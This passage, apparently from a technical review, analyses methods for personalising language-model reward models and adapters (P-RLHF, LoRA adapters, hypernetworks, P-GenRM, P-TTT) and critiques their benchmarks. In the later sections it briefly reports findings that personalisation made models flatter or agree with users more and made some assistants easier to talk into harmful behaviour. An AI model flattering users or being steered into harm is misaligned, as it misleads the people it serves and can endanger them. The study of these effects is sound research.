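The third experiment used the conversations of PRISM's 1,500 participants. Li and colleagues held out some participants and trained on 6,431 comparisons from the rest, so most people contributed only a few. They gave both the P-RLHF model and an ordinary DPO model the participants' descriptions of themselves. The best version of P-RLHF beat ordinary DPO in 65.8% of comparisons, and beat the answers that participants had chosen in the original study in 60.5%.

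GPT-4o, not the participants, judged these answers, after reading each participant's background, stated preferences and other ratings. It judged 76 samples from 20 people, so the margin of error would be about 11 percentage points either way even if the samples were independent. Li and colleagues also counted a tie as a win for both sides, so two equally good models could each score above 50%. Ten of the 20 people were new to the model, so it had no personal block for them. Any gain on their samples therefore came from the generic user or from better use of their descriptions, not from their past choices.

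A version without the descriptions is a more direct test of what the model learned from the choices. It won 51.3% of comparisons on the same 76 samples, which may be no advantage once ties are counted. It won 65.4% on a larger set of 256 conversation turns from 70 people. The larger set is better evidence that the training helped, but the gap between the two results shows that 76 samples are too few to establish much.

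### A separate adapter for each user

P-RLHF stores little for each user. For example, a block of ten embeddings with 4,096 numbers each takes 40,960 numbers. A personal adapter usually takes more numbers, but it changes the calculations throughout the model instead of adding to the prompt.

The most common kind of adapter is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. It leaves a weight matrix $W$ unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, so that user $u$'s version is

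$$W_u=W+B_uA_u$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 8, $B_u$ has 8 columns and $A_u$ has 8 rows, so together they contain 65,536 weights, or 0.4% as many.

Tan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Democratizing Large Language Models via Personalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning*, introduced the approach under the name One PEFT Per User. They first trained Llama 2 7B, an open-weight model from Meta, to do a task on other people's data, then trained one adapter for each test user on that user's own history. The tasks came from LaMP, a public benchmark that includes tagging films, predicting the stars in a product review and writing headlines in a journalist's style. The test users were the 100 most active on each task, and their histories averaged between 56 and 960 items, depending on the task.

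Personal adapters raised accuracy in film tagging from 47.8% to 60.0%. In headline generation, ROUGE-1, which measures the word overlap between the generated and real headlines, rose only slightly, from 0.186 to 0.191. On most tasks, combining an adapter with past items or a written profile in the prompt worked best.

### Sharing and generating adapters

Storing a separate adapter for each user takes a lot of space at scale. In *LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization* (Augenstein, Ding and colleagues, 2026), a rank-4 adapter for a model with a billion weights has 630,272 weights, and a rank-32 adapter has about 5 million. At two bytes per weight, adapters for a million users would need 1.3 terabytes at rank 4 and 10 terabytes at rank 32.

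One remedy is to let users share most of the adapter. In *PLUME*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), who are not the group behind P-RLHF, train a common pair of matrices $A$ and $B$ on everyone's data and insert a small personal matrix $c_u$ between them to give $Bc_uA$. At rank 8, $c_u$ has only 64 entries. Even with some further personal weights, the method can need less than 5% of the storage of a standard adapter. Its most compact version came close to separate adapters on product reviews, with a ROUGE-1 of 0.437 against 0.442, and slightly beat them on headlines. Personal adapters with more weights brought no further improvement, which the researchers attribute to overfitting, where a model learns chance patterns in a small dataset. The survey *Personalization of Large Language Models* (2024) describes another method, PER-PCS, in which users share pieces of their adapters and assemble new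 ones from them.

Other researchers generate each user's adapter instead of training it. They use a hypernetwork, a network whose output is the weights of another network. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork*, start with a written summary of the user's history and a few relevant past items. An encoder turns this text into a list of numbers, and the hypernetwork uses them to produce the adapter's matrices for every layer. During training, the researchers attach the generated adapter to the language model, measure how well the model predicts the user's later behaviour and adjust the hypernetwork to improve the predictions. Generating an adapter took 0.57 seconds, while training one took 20.44 seconds. For a million users, generating the adapters would take about a week on the same equipment, and training them would take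 about eight months.

Tan and colleagues also tested the method on users whose profiles were unlike those in the training data. The generated adapters averaged 58.1% accuracy on classification tasks, compared with 52.8% for adapters trained on each user's own history. Putting the whole history in the prompt did nearly as well, at 57.5%, but each answer took about 14 times as long.

It is unclear how much of this gain depends on knowing the particular user. When the researchers substituted a random profile, accuracy fell only to 57.0%. The average error in predicting product ratings rose from 0.258 to 0.276 stars, compared with 0.465 for the model without an adapter, so much of the improvement in rating predictions did not require the right profile. Shuffling the profiles lowered accuracy more, to 53.5%, so the hypernetwork does use some of their content.

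Augenstein and colleagues at Google generate an adapter on the user's phone from eight examples of the user's writing. On Amazon reviews, ROUGE-1 (on a scale of 0 to 100) was 33.1 with one adapter shared by all users, 33.3 with an adapter trained on the user's eight examples and 34.1 with a generated one. When they generated each user's adapter from someone else's examples, the score fell to 31.9, below the shared adapter's.

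This swap, which Shenfeld and colleagues' trial with volunteers lacked, rules out the explanation that the adapters improve the answers for everyone. But it can't show what an adapter learned about its user. If one user mostly reviews novels and another mostly reviews power tools, swapping their adapters will make the answers worse even if neither adapter contains anything about taste. Augenstein and colleagues also expect generated adapters to work badly for anyone who differs from all the training users, and think such people would need adapters trained on their own data. The results for unusual users in the 2025 experiments suggest otherwise, but those users were still doing the same tasks as everyone else.

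### Style, taste and conduct under uncertainty

Training on a person's text rewards the adapter for predicting each next word, so it can learn any pattern that makes the words easier to predict, including vocabulary, favourite subjects and a habit of complaining about delivery. Tan and colleagues describe a user who often tagged films "based on a book", and the adapter learned to predict that tag. It may have learned what this person notices about films, or only which tag they use most.

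Choices between answers are better evidence of taste, because the person has seen an alternative and rejected it, but they are still choices about text. A lawyer might hedge every claim in her emails and yet put most of her savings into a friend's start-up. An adapter trained on her emails would write cautiously, and P-RLHF might too if she prefers answers with caveats. An assistant that picked safe investments for her on this evidence would be generalising from her prose style, because neither the emails nor the choices record how she acts when she has something to lose.

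Some texts do describe risky decisions. For example, the lawyer might review a cheap flight with a tight connection that she nearly missed. But, as with Kate's restaurant booking, we can't infer her tolerance for risk from the choice alone. We would also need to know her estimate of the odds, which the review probably won't state.

Personal histories have one advantage over PRISM's ratings, in that people wrote the reviews and chose the tags for their own purposes. Tan and colleagues also used earlier items to predict later ones, so the habits their adapters learned lasted long enough to be useful. This was not a retest, since nobody faced the same item twice. The researchers acknowledge that interests change and that a history may contain conflicts, but their method trains a single adapter on the whole history.

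### Trying an adapter on unfamiliar material

Tan and colleagues came closest to a transfer test when they trained adapters on only the 100 items in each user's history that least resembled the test question. The table gives results for prompts that contained no past items.

| Task and measure | No personal adapter | Adapter, full history | Adapter, least similar items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a citation (accuracy) | 65.9% | 68.3% | 68.3% |
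| Predicting a product rating (average error in stars) | 0.223 | 0.179 | 0.196 |
| Writing a paper's title (ROUGE-1) | 0.476 | 0.519 | 0.493 |
| Paraphrasing a tweet (ROUGE-1) | 0.527 | 0.539 | 0.528 |

Adapters kept some of their benefit on the first three tasks, so they had learned something broader than how to copy the nearest past example. They kept almost none on tweets. The test covered only new subject matter within one activity, such as reviews of other products, and each task had only 107 to 123 test questions.

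The citation task also differs in form from the adapter's training data. The adapter learns from a researcher's publications, then has to pick which of two papers that researcher cited. The improvement from 65.9% to 68.3% is three more correct answers out of 123. The gain could easily come from knowledge of the researcher's field, which would help predict citations even if the adapter learned nothing about how the researcher chooses between papers.

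On a film-tagging task, Tan and colleagues removed parts of the user's history to test which parts the adapter needed. Accuracy was 47.8% with no adapter, 48.6% with an adapter trained only on descriptions of the films the user had tagged, and 49.9% with one trained only on the tags. It rose to 60.0% only when the training data paired each film with the tag the user gave it.

Both the 2024 paper and its 2025 successor acknowledge that their data mainly cover one task per user. The researchers therefore could not test whether an adapter trained on someone's film tags helps predict that person's product ratings, or any other decision outside the activity the training data came from.

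## P-GenRM and P-TTT, reward models that work from a user's past choices

The reward-feature model and most personal adapters must be fitted to each new user. A reward model can avoid this by reading the user's past choices each time it scores an answer. The simplest way is in-context learning. The developer puts a few of the user's earlier comparisons in the prompt, with each answer labelled "chosen" or "rejected", and the model infers from them how to score a new answer.

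### Why past choices in the prompt may not be enough

In *Using Context Is Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether models trained this way follow the labels. They gave small reward models, with 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, four past comparisons from a simulated user, then swapped the labels in some comparisons and left the text unchanged. They kept only swaps that reversed the simulated user's preference between the two new answers, so a model that followed the labels should have changed its prediction every time. Models that had been right before the swap changed their prediction in only 14% of cases on average.

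The examples did affect the models' predictions. On a dataset with two kinds of simulated user, past comparisons raised one model's accuracy on its training data from 48% to 97%, but its accuracy on new prompts was 53%, barely better than chance. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models rely on shortcuts, such as which questions a user has asked before, and fail to connect each label with its answer. Telling the model to pay attention to the labels did not reliably help. On a dataset with four kinds of user, the share of predictions that changed after a swap fell from 21% to 8% with this instruction.

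Larger models may make better use of past choices, although Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o gained nothing from ten examples in Barreto and colleagues' experiment. In *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) found that adding selected examples to the prompt raised Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy on PRISM slightly, from 54.4% to 57.8%.

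### P-GenRM writes criteria before it scores

*P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) trains a reward model to write out its reasoning about the user before it gives a score. The model reads the new prompt, three of the user's past comparisons and any preferences the user has stated. It then writes a profile of the user for the current situation and turns this into criteria with percentage weights. It marks each candidate answer from 1 to 10 on every criterion and adds up the weighted marks. For example, an answer marked 8 on a criterion weighted 60% and 5 on one weighted 40% scores 6.8.

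The criteria can differ between prompts from the same person. In one example, a PRISM participant asks for music recommendations, and the analysis gives creativity a weight of 10%. When the same participant asks whether people are responsible for their immoral actions, the analysis drops creativity and gives openness to philosophical discussion a weight of 15%. Changing the criteria makes sense because people want different things in different settings. But the new criterion may reflect the topic more than the person, since most people who ask a philosophical question want a philosophical answer.

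Training has three stages:

1. OpenAI's o3 model writes example evaluations from users' choices and stated preferences. P-GenRM learns to imitate a filtered set of them.
2. P-GenRM practises without seeing the stated preferences. It earns 1 point for scoring the user's chosen answer above the rejected one, and up to 0.5 points if another language model finds that its reasoning covers what the user said they wanted. Where users have stated no preferences, a language model makes some up from their choices.
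3. The training data contain a growing share of difficult comparisons, and only the point for the correct choice remains.

On PRISM, the 8-billion-parameter version scored 52.0% before training, 57.1% after the first stage, 63.8% after the second and 65.3% after the third. Removing the reward for covering the user's stated preferences lowered the second-stage score only to 62.7%, a drop not much larger than the standard errors of 0.6 to 0.7 points. The model could therefore predict choices almost as well without being rewarded for making its profiles agree with what users said about themselves.

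### Several judgements and similar users

P-GenRM writes a somewhat different profile each time it runs, even from the same choices. Zhang and colleagues reduce this noise by running it several times and averaging the scores. They also borrow from other users. They convert the written profiles into lists of numbers, sort them into 50 clusters called prototypes, and adjust the centre of each cluster to help predict its members' choices. When a user needs a score, the system finds the nearest prototype, picks the most similar users and has P-GenRM judge the answers from their histories too. With $m$ judgements from the user's own history and $n$ from similar users, the final score is

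$$s=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{x=1}^{m}s_x^{\text{own}}+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{w=1}^{n}s_w^{\text{similar}}$$

The two averages count equally, whatever the values of $m$ and $n$. Suppose the judgements based on the user's own choices average 7 for answer A and 6 for answer B, while those based on similar users average 5 for A and 7 for B. B then wins with a total of 13 to A's 12, although A scores higher on the judgements based on the user's own choices.

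The main tests used PRISM and Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous chatbots. Ryan and colleagues had filtered both datasets to keep comparisons where automated judges disagreed. The table gives accuracy for models with 8 billion parameters.

| Method | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled reward model | 67.2% | 63.3% |
| Pooled model trained with SynthesizeMe profiles | 69.8% | 62.8% |
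| P-GenRM, one judgement | 72.7% | 65.3% |
| P-GenRM, 32 own judgements | 75.6% | 67.7% |
| P-GenRM, 16 own and 8 from similar users | 75.9% | 68.1% |
| P-GenRM, 8 from similar users only | 66.9% | 57.7% |

A single judgement from P-GenRM beat the best earlier method by two to three points. This gain is better established on PRISM than on Chatbot Arena, because the standard error was about 0.6 points on PRISM and nearly 2 on Chatbot Arena. Combining 16 judgements from the user's history with 8 from similar users added another three points on average, but 32 judgements from the user's history alone did almost as well. Increasing the number of similar users from 8 to 16 reduced accuracy to below that of a single judgement.

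Accuracy on Chatbot Arena rose from 59.8% with one past comparison to 72.7% with three, but did not improve with a fourth. This suggests that the profiles do not keep getting more accurate as choices are added. Perhaps three comparisons are enough to identify a broad type of user, and the model can learn little more from further choices.

Zhang and colleagues also tested P-GenRM on LaMP-QA, a set of personal questions from the StackExchange websites that were not in its training data. Six language models answered the questions, and three models, two of them from the same six, scored the answers against what each questioner had said they needed. These scores gave one ranking of the six models. P-GenRM produced another, using three items from each user's history. The correlation between the two rankings averaged 0.638 across three subject areas, compared with 0.619 when Qwen3-235B, a much larger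 model without this training, replaced P-GenRM.

This lead is tiny. With six models to rank, the correlation can only change in steps of 0.057. P-GenRM was one step ahead in two subject areas and one step behind in the third, so its overall lead amounts to one step in one ranking. The test also compares the models' average quality, so it does not show whether P-GenRM picks the right answer for a given person.

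### P-TTT turns past choices into temporary weights

Wang and colleagues' own method, Preference-Aligned Test-Time Training (P-TTT), is designed so that the labels always enter the calculation. Just before scoring, it makes a temporary copy of some of the reward model's weights and adjusts the copy using the user's past comparisons. This takes only one pass through the network, without the repeated corrections of ordinary training.

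Inside the network, a list of numbers represents each complete answer. Let $k_i^{+}$ be the list for the chosen answer in comparison $i$ and $k_i^{-}$ the list for the rejected one. Let $v$ be a direction that the model associates with high scores. Each past comparison changes the weight matrix $W$ as follows, where $\eta$ sets the size of the step:

$$W_i=W_{i-1}+\eta\,v\,(k_i^{+}-k_i^{-})^{\top}$$

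In the simplified, single-layer case that Wang and colleagues analyse, the score of a new answer with representation $k$ then changes by

$$\Delta r=c\sum_i (k_i^{+}-k_i^{-})\cdot k$$

where $c$ is a positive constant. An answer gains if it resembles the answers the user chose more than those the user rejected. Reversing every label reverses the change exactly. When the researchers repeated the label-swapping test, P-TTT changed its prediction in 78% of cases. The shared model's own opinion of the answers, which the swap does not affect, can account for some of the rest.

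In this simplified case, P-TTT is a reward-feature model whose personal weights are the sum of the differences between chosen and rejected answers. It therefore has the same problem separating caution from length. If the chosen answer was one unit more cautious and one unit longer in all four past comparisons, the differences add up to (4, 4). A short cautious answer differs from a long incautious one by (1, −1), and the dot product of the two vectors is zero. The personal weights then favour neither answer, so the ranking depends only on the shared model.

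The sum also discards information about reliability. Two opposite choices between the same answers cancel out, so a user who keeps changing their mind looks like a user with no history. Old and recent choices count equally, so if someone's tastes have changed, P-TTT averages their old tastes with their new ones.

Wang and colleagues compared P-TTT with eight other methods. The table shows four of the nine, all using Llama 3.2 1B.

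| Method | Two user types | Four user types | PersonalLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled reward model | 49.9% | 58.5% | 50.0% |
| Past choices in the prompt | 51.9% | 60.1% | 56.0% |
| Meta Reward Modeling | 70.7% | 62.3% | 57.4% |
| P-TTT | 74.5% | 64.6% | 62.5% |

P-TTT beat the best alternative by an average of 3.9 points across both model sizes and all three datasets. It also ran 1.7 to 1.8 times as fast as putting the user's past choices in the prompt, because the model did not have to process them again for every new answer. Keeping those choices in the prompt as well hardly changed accuracy.

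All of these users were simulated. In the dataset with two types of user, one type always prefers the more helpful answer and the other always prefers the more honest one, so P-TTT only has to identify a user's type. Both types also appear in the training data. PersonalLLM is more varied, with 100 users in training and 20 more at test time, but Wang and colleagues report a single accuracy figure for familiar and new users combined.

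### Working from a sample of someone's writing

Some users have made no comparisons but have written emails or essays. In *PersRM-R1*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) train a reward model to read one to three samples of a person's writing, describe the style and score new texts by how well they match it. The model is first trained to imitate reasoning written by a larger model, then is rewarded whenever it scores the matching text higher.

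With one sample, the 7-billion-parameter version picked the matching text 93.8% of the time for news articles and 94.6% for a collection of emails, essays and other writing. It still scored 92.3% on blogs, interviews and chat logs, which were not in its training data. These results suggest that it learned features of style that are not specific to one genre, but the tests covered only five and three authors respectively. Llama 3.1 70B did about as well without special training.

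The researchers call these features "personality traits", but they counted two texts as a correct match if the same person wrote both, or if one was a copy of the other with a few words replaced by synonyms. None of the writers said which text they would rather read, and someone who writes long, hesitant emails may well want short, confident answers.

### Is a written profile evidence of an attitude?

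Users can read and correct a written profile, which is a clear advantage over a list of weights. If a user's choices could reflect a preference for either caution or length, and the profile wrongly says "prefers long answers", the user can delete that line. The correction adds information that the choices didn't contain, provided the user knows why they made those choices.

Without a correction, a convincing profile of a user is weak evidence, because language models can explain almost any choice. In *Whose Boat Does it Float?* (2025), models described the kind of person who might prefer the chosen answer in a comparison and the kind who might prefer the rejected one. GPT-4o rated both sets of descriptions almost equally accurate. A model could therefore have written a believable profile even if the user had made the opposite choice.

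The reasoning in a profile may not match the weights that result. In P-GenRM's example about moral responsibility, "values" matter more to this participant on ethical topics, according to the analysis, yet their weight is 5%, compared with 10% for the same person's request for music.

SynthesizeMe, a method from Ryan and colleagues, guesses the reasons behind a user's choices, keeps the guesses that help predict other choices and summarises them in a profile. The researchers compared these profiles with what PRISM participants had said they wanted from a language model. GPT-4o-mini rated 56% of the profiles from their largest model as strong matches for the right participant's statement, but it also gave that rating to 46–47% of profiles paired with a random participant, so most of the apparent agreement came from wishes that many people share. In predicting users' choices on PRISM, the model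 scored 53.8% with a profile alone, slightly less than with no information about the user.

Zhang and colleagues had more success with o3 on a sample of PRISM. The model's accuracy rose from 62.4% with no information about the user to 64.0% when it first inferred a profile, and to 64.2% when it instead read the participant's own description of how the AI should behave. On this evidence, asking the user directly works about as well as inferring a profile. Training can make profiles more specific. In *POPI* (2025), summaries were nearly interchangeable between users before training and distinct afterwards.

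A profile written in ordinary words can also seem to cover more than the data do. If a user prefers answers with caveats, a model may write that "the user is cautious". An assistant choosing investments could easily take that to mean the user avoids financial risk.

Some researchers have asked people to judge profiles of themselves. In *LLM-Based User Personas for Recommendations at Scale* (2026), thousands of users of a video platform rated labels that a language model had written for groups of videos they had watched. Over 80% said the label summarised the videos very or extremely closely, and 71% said they were strongly interested in watching more on the topic. The ratings of how well the labels summarised the videos concerned only their subject, so they don't show whether the labels captured why users watched them.

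Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, ran a closer test in two experiments. In one, 450 people chose between actions in moral dilemmas, and in the other, 449 people chose films. A language model listed possible reasons for such choices and condensed them into ten dimensions, such as privacy for the dilemmas and emotional depth for the films. After each choice, the system showed participants a plain-language description of what it had inferred about them. They could remove a statement or change its strength, for example from "like" to "indifferent", and the system moved its estimate of their preferences towards the corrected version.

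The model predicted held-back choices better when restricted to the named dimensions than when restricted to random ones, so the named dimensions captured something useful about how people chose. Participants were consistently more likely to endorse their profiles after editing them, but the edits improved predictions less consistently. People may approve of a profile partly because they helped write it, so their approval is weaker evidence of the profile's accuracy than a correct prediction of a later choice.

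## Comparing the methods on simulated and real users

Most developers test their method on data they chose themselves, which makes the accuracy figures hard to compare. A fair comparison needs the same users for every method and many choices from each user. Few people will compare hundreds of answers, so researchers often simulate users instead.

### Users made from reward models

Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2025), in *PersonalLLM*, built the simulated users that several of the studies above relied on. They took 10,402 open-ended prompts and collected eight answers to each from strong models of 2024, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus. Because all eight answers were meant to be good, a preference between them should depend mostly on taste. Ten existing reward models then scored every answer. A simulated user $u$ is a set of ten weights, and their score for an answer is a weighted sum of the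 ten models' scores:

$$R_u(x,y)=\sum_{b=1}^{10} w_{u,b}\,\mathrm{RM}_b(x,y)$$

Suppose only two of the reward models have nonzero weight. One gives answer A a score of 2 and answer B a score of 1, and the other gives A 0 and B 3. A user with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 scores A at 1.6 and B at 1.4, so they pick A. A user with equal weights scores A at 1 and B at 2, so they pick B. Each user will make the same choice every time a researcher asks.

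The weights come from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces random positive numbers that add up to one. When the distribution's parameter α is tiny, almost all of a user's weight falls on one reward model, and when α is large, all users have similar weights.

These users disagree with each other more than users simulated the usual way, by having a model score answers as a described person would ("a retired nurse from Ohio"). A majority of these users preferred the same answer for only about half of the prompts, compared with nearly 90% for the described people. Zollo and colleagues also gave their users survey questions that Americans had answered. The two sets of opinions matched with a score of 0.839, where 1 is a perfect match. The score compares whole populations, so it could be high even if no simulated user resembled any actual person. The researchers claim only that their users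 provide a demanding setting for developing methods, not that they depict human behaviour faithfully.

PersonalLLM can therefore test whether a method recovers a fixed weighting, but not whether people have one. This matters most for methods that, like the benchmark, assume a fixed weighting. One such method is LoRe, which Bose and colleagues tested on PersonalLLM's simulated users.

Their most diverse setting used an α of 0.001, as did *PAFO* (2026), which simulated 100 users with 20 samples each. At that value, each user's preferences are practically those of one of the ten reward models. Four well-chosen comparisons could in principle identify which one, so the task is closer to sorting users into ten types than to learning an individual's preferences.

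### Eight methods on the same data

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, tested eight methods on three datasets, mostly using Llama 2 7B. Two of the methods ignore who the user is. The other six include a reward-model version of P-RLHF and Group Preference Optimisation (GPO), which trains a small extra network on many users to predict a person's preferences from a few examples.

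P-SOUPS has six simulated users with opposing tastes in expertise, detail and style. For PersonalLLM, the researchers treated each of eight reward models as a separate user, without mixing them. The third dataset contains the real choices of the five most active annotators who compared summaries of Reddit posts. The table gives accuracy with the largest training sets.

| | P-SOUPS (simulated) | PersonalLLM (simulated) | Reddit summaries (real) |
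|---|---|---|---|
| *Comparisons on which any users disagree* | *100%* | *87%* | *49%* |
| Existing reward model, no further training | 51% | 62% | 65% |
| Pooled reward model | 49% | 74% | 64% |
| User's ID in the prompt | 50% | 72% | 61% |
| User's past choices in the prompt | 48% | 51% | 49% |
| Variational preference learning | 62% | 74% | 64% |
| GPO | 51% | 81% | 59% |
| Separate reward model for each user | 80% | 86% | 62% |
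| P-RLHF reward model | 86% | 88% | 68% |

On P-SOUPS, where users disagree about everything, the P-RLHF model beat the model that received only a user ID by 36 points. On the Reddit summaries, the P-RLHF model beat the pooled model by four points and a model not trained on these annotators by three. With only 1,000 training samples, every method did worse on the summaries than the model not trained on these annotators.

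Personal taste was probably not the main difficulty with the summaries. A model that always predicted the majority's choice would have matched each annotator 81–87% of the time, although that range is inflated if it counts the annotator's own vote. The best model matched them 68% of the time, so it often failed to predict choices on which the annotators agreed.

Averages also hide how much the methods differ on unusual users. One PersonalLLM user agreed with the majority only 33% of the time. The P-RLHF model, the best on average, predicted 57% of this user's choices, compared with 71% for a separate model and 81% for GPO.

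### How many choices a new user must supply

Dong and colleagues also tested the methods on new PersonalLLM users, using 30, 100 or 300 choices from each. A separate model trained on a user's full data reached 85% accuracy, which served as the ceiling. GPO reached 83% with 30 choices and 85% with 100. The pooled model scored 74%, and using the model of the most similar existing user gave at most 75%. Training the pooled model further on the new user's choices lowered its accuracy slightly, even with 300 choices.

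Asking a real person to make thirty choices would be reasonable, but the researchers ran this test only on simulated users. GPO's results on the Reddit annotators give little reason to expect the same results with real people. With 1,000 training samples, GPO scored 50%, no better than chance, and it never matched the untrained model.

### Costs to safety and general ability

A reward model trained on one person's tastes may lose other abilities. Dong and colleagues checked for this with RewardBench, a standard test of whether a reward model scores the better of two answers higher. Before this training, their model was correct on 92% of safety questions and 84% of reasoning questions.

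| Training data | Method | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | Pooled | 70% | 58% |
| P-SOUPS | Separate for each user | 82% | 77% |
| PersonalLLM | Pooled | 83% | 75% |
| PersonalLLM | Separate for each user | 88% | 83% |
| Reddit summaries | Pooled | 87% | 83% |
| Reddit summaries | Separate for each user | 93% | 84% |

The researchers call these losses a "personalization tax" and put them at up to 20%. But the pooled models, which aren't personalised, lost more than the separate ones on every dataset, so the more likely cause is further training on choices that have little to do with safety or reasoning. The pooled P-SOUPS model is a poor control because it had to learn from directly contradictory choices, but the same pattern appears on PersonalLLM. These figures also describe only the model that scores answers, not how often an assistant trained with it would write something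 dangerous.

Studies of assistants themselves have found that personalization can make them either less safe or safer. In *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026), assistants that remembered ordinary, harmless facts about a user were easier to talk into harmful behaviour in most categories. Those that stored detailed episodes became less safe than those that stored abstract summaries. *CASTLE* (2026), by contrast, found that giving models a structured profile of a student raised the average safety score of every model tested. Both findings could be right, because knowing about someone can help a model identify what would be dangerous for that person but can also make a harmful request look legitimate.

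Personalisation can also cause problems unrelated to safety. Across 13 models, *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) found that it could lower benchmark accuracy, narrow the range of answers and make models agree with the user more. User profiles were the main cause. Having the model review its own answer removed irrelevant mentions of the profile but did not remove the deeper effects.

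### Answers written to a person's own criteria

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) combines real users' needs with answers written by a language model. It uses 2,830 questions from LaMP-QA, each from a different user and with about five criteria drawn from what that user needed. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, wrote one answer that met the criteria and another that deliberately avoided them. A reward model passes if it scores the first answer higher.

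Five annotators rated the answers from 1 to 5, and the researchers regenerated the answers that drew criticism, which covered 156 questions in the first round and 26 in the second. The preferred answers averaged 4.8 to 4.9 for meeting the user's criteria, and the rejected ones averaged 1.4 to 1.5. The annotators hadn't asked the questions themselves, so they checked whether an answer met the listed criteria, not whether the questioner would have liked it.

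Ma and colleagues' own ratings don't quite support their conclusion that the two answers differ only in how well they suit the user. The rejected answers also scored 0.3 to 0.7 points lower on accuracy, relevance and helpfulness. A classifier using only common function words, such as "the" and "of", distinguished preferred from rejected answers 61–65% of the time.

Without any information about the user, the models picked the answer written for that user at most 75.94% of the time. Gemini 3 Flash achieved this score on questions about lifestyle and personal development. The score may be inflated because Gemini also wrote both answers. When the researchers gave Gemini the user's criteria, its accuracy rose to between 97.8% and 99.1%, so the pairs are easy to judge for anyone who knows what the user wants.

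Inferring those wishes from a user's history was much harder. Adding the user's earlier questions to the prompt lowered accuracy. A separate model trained to turn the history into likely criteria restored the lost accuracy, and often raised it above the score without a history.

A benchmark score is useful to a developer only if it predicts how well the reward model will work in practice. Ma and colleagues tested this with six reward models and a small language model. Each reward model first picked the best of 16 candidate answers, then served as the training signal for the language model. Another model judged the resulting answers against the users' criteria. The rank correlation between benchmark scores and these results was 0.26 for picking answers and 0.37 for training. PRISM and Chatbot Arena comparisons gave correlations between 0.03 and 0.14.

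With only six models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The researchers reply that each model's accuracy rests on about a thousand comparisons per subject area. That makes the individual scores precise, but it doesn't add any models to the ranking. InternLM2 1.8B came last on the benchmark but second in both practical tests, and without it the correlations would be 0.70 and 0.90. The benchmark may well be a useful guide, but this experiment is too small to show it.

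### One method on simulated and real people

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested P-RLHF on the people whose choices had trained it. They invited back 530 PRISM participants almost two years after the original study. They had trained Llama 3.1 8B on the old ratings in two ways, with P-RLHF and with ordinary DPO on everyone's pooled choices. Participants talked to both models without knowing which was which. They also talked to the original Llama and to a version with a description of the participant in its prompt.

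| Model | Chosen as best first answer | Rating after the conversation, compared with the original |
|---|---|---|
| P-RLHF | 31.8% | +5.8 points out of 100 |
| Pooled DPO | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Original Llama | 22.0% | – |
| Description in the prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Pooled training alone would have produced three-quarters of P-RLHF's gain in ratings. P-RLHF's ratings were 1.5 points higher than the pooled model's, a difference just large enough to be statistically significant. The two models' first answers were about equally long, so length doesn't explain the difference. The model with a description in its prompt wrote the shortest answers, which explains much of its poor result. Training on preferences also made the models flatter users more, by half a point on a ten-point scale, and participants gave higher ratings to more flattering answers.

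P-RLHF's advantage over pooled training was 37 points on P-SOUPS, 14 on PersonalLLM and 4 on the Reddit summaries, and here it was 3 points in first choices. A simple model explains most of this pattern. Suppose two equally large groups disagree on a share $d$ of comparisons, and everyone reverses their usual choice with probability $e$. A perfect personal model is right with probability $1-e$, while a perfect pooled model can do no better than a coin toss where the groups disagree. Personalisation then raises accuracy by

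$$d\left(\tfrac{1}{2}-e\right)$$

The gain is 50 points if users disagree about everything and never waver, but it falls to 9 points, even with unlimited data, if they disagree on 30% of comparisons and waver 20% of the time. PRISM participants supplied only a few dozen ratings each. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the gap is also small because pooled training can learn which answers suit which kinds of question, so people who keep raising the same subjects already get some of the benefit.

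The researchers then repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant, based on that person's demographics and what they had written about their values and wishes. As a group, the simulated users rated the four models almost exactly as the participants had, with a correlation of at least 0.98. They were much worse at predicting individuals. They picked a participant's favourite model 40% of the time when they read that person's actual conversations, and 32% of the time when they held their own. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time, and participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 69% of the time.

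The simulated users that held their own conversations ranked the first model listed as best in 45% of trials and the last in 7%, whereas real users showed only a slight preference for one position. The simulated users that read the real conversations also reversed the order of the top two models, the comparison that matters most for personalisation. GPT-4o is an old model and the role-play was simple, so better simulations are possible. But a developer who had relied on this simulation would have learned that preference training helps and little about whether to personalise it.

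### Which of the four checks the tests include

None of these studies asks a person to judge the same answers again after a delay.

| Study | Repetition | Rewording | Another domain | Real consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zollo and colleagues | No; users never change | No | New topics, but with the same weights by design | No |
| Dong and colleagues | No | No | No | No |
| Ma and colleagues | No; one question per user | Answers only | No | No |
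| Kirk and colleagues | Same people, new conversations | No | Emotional wellbeing | Hypothetical payments |

Dong and colleagues list the consistency of their simulated users as perfect and enter a question mark for the five real annotators, whose data contain no repeated questions. Zollo and colleagues leave changes in preference over time to future work. Kirk and colleagues showed participants their own 2023 statements about how an AI should behave, and 92% agreed that the statements still reflected their preferences. This is weaker evidence of stability than a retest, because people may endorse their old words when they see them. Nearly half edited their statements, although most of the changes were small.

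Ma and colleagues had a language model paraphrase every answer, and the accuracy of six reward models changed by no more than 2.1 points. This makes it less likely that the reward models were responding to particular phrases. Nobody reworded the questions or checked whether the users' own preferences would stay the same if the wording changed.

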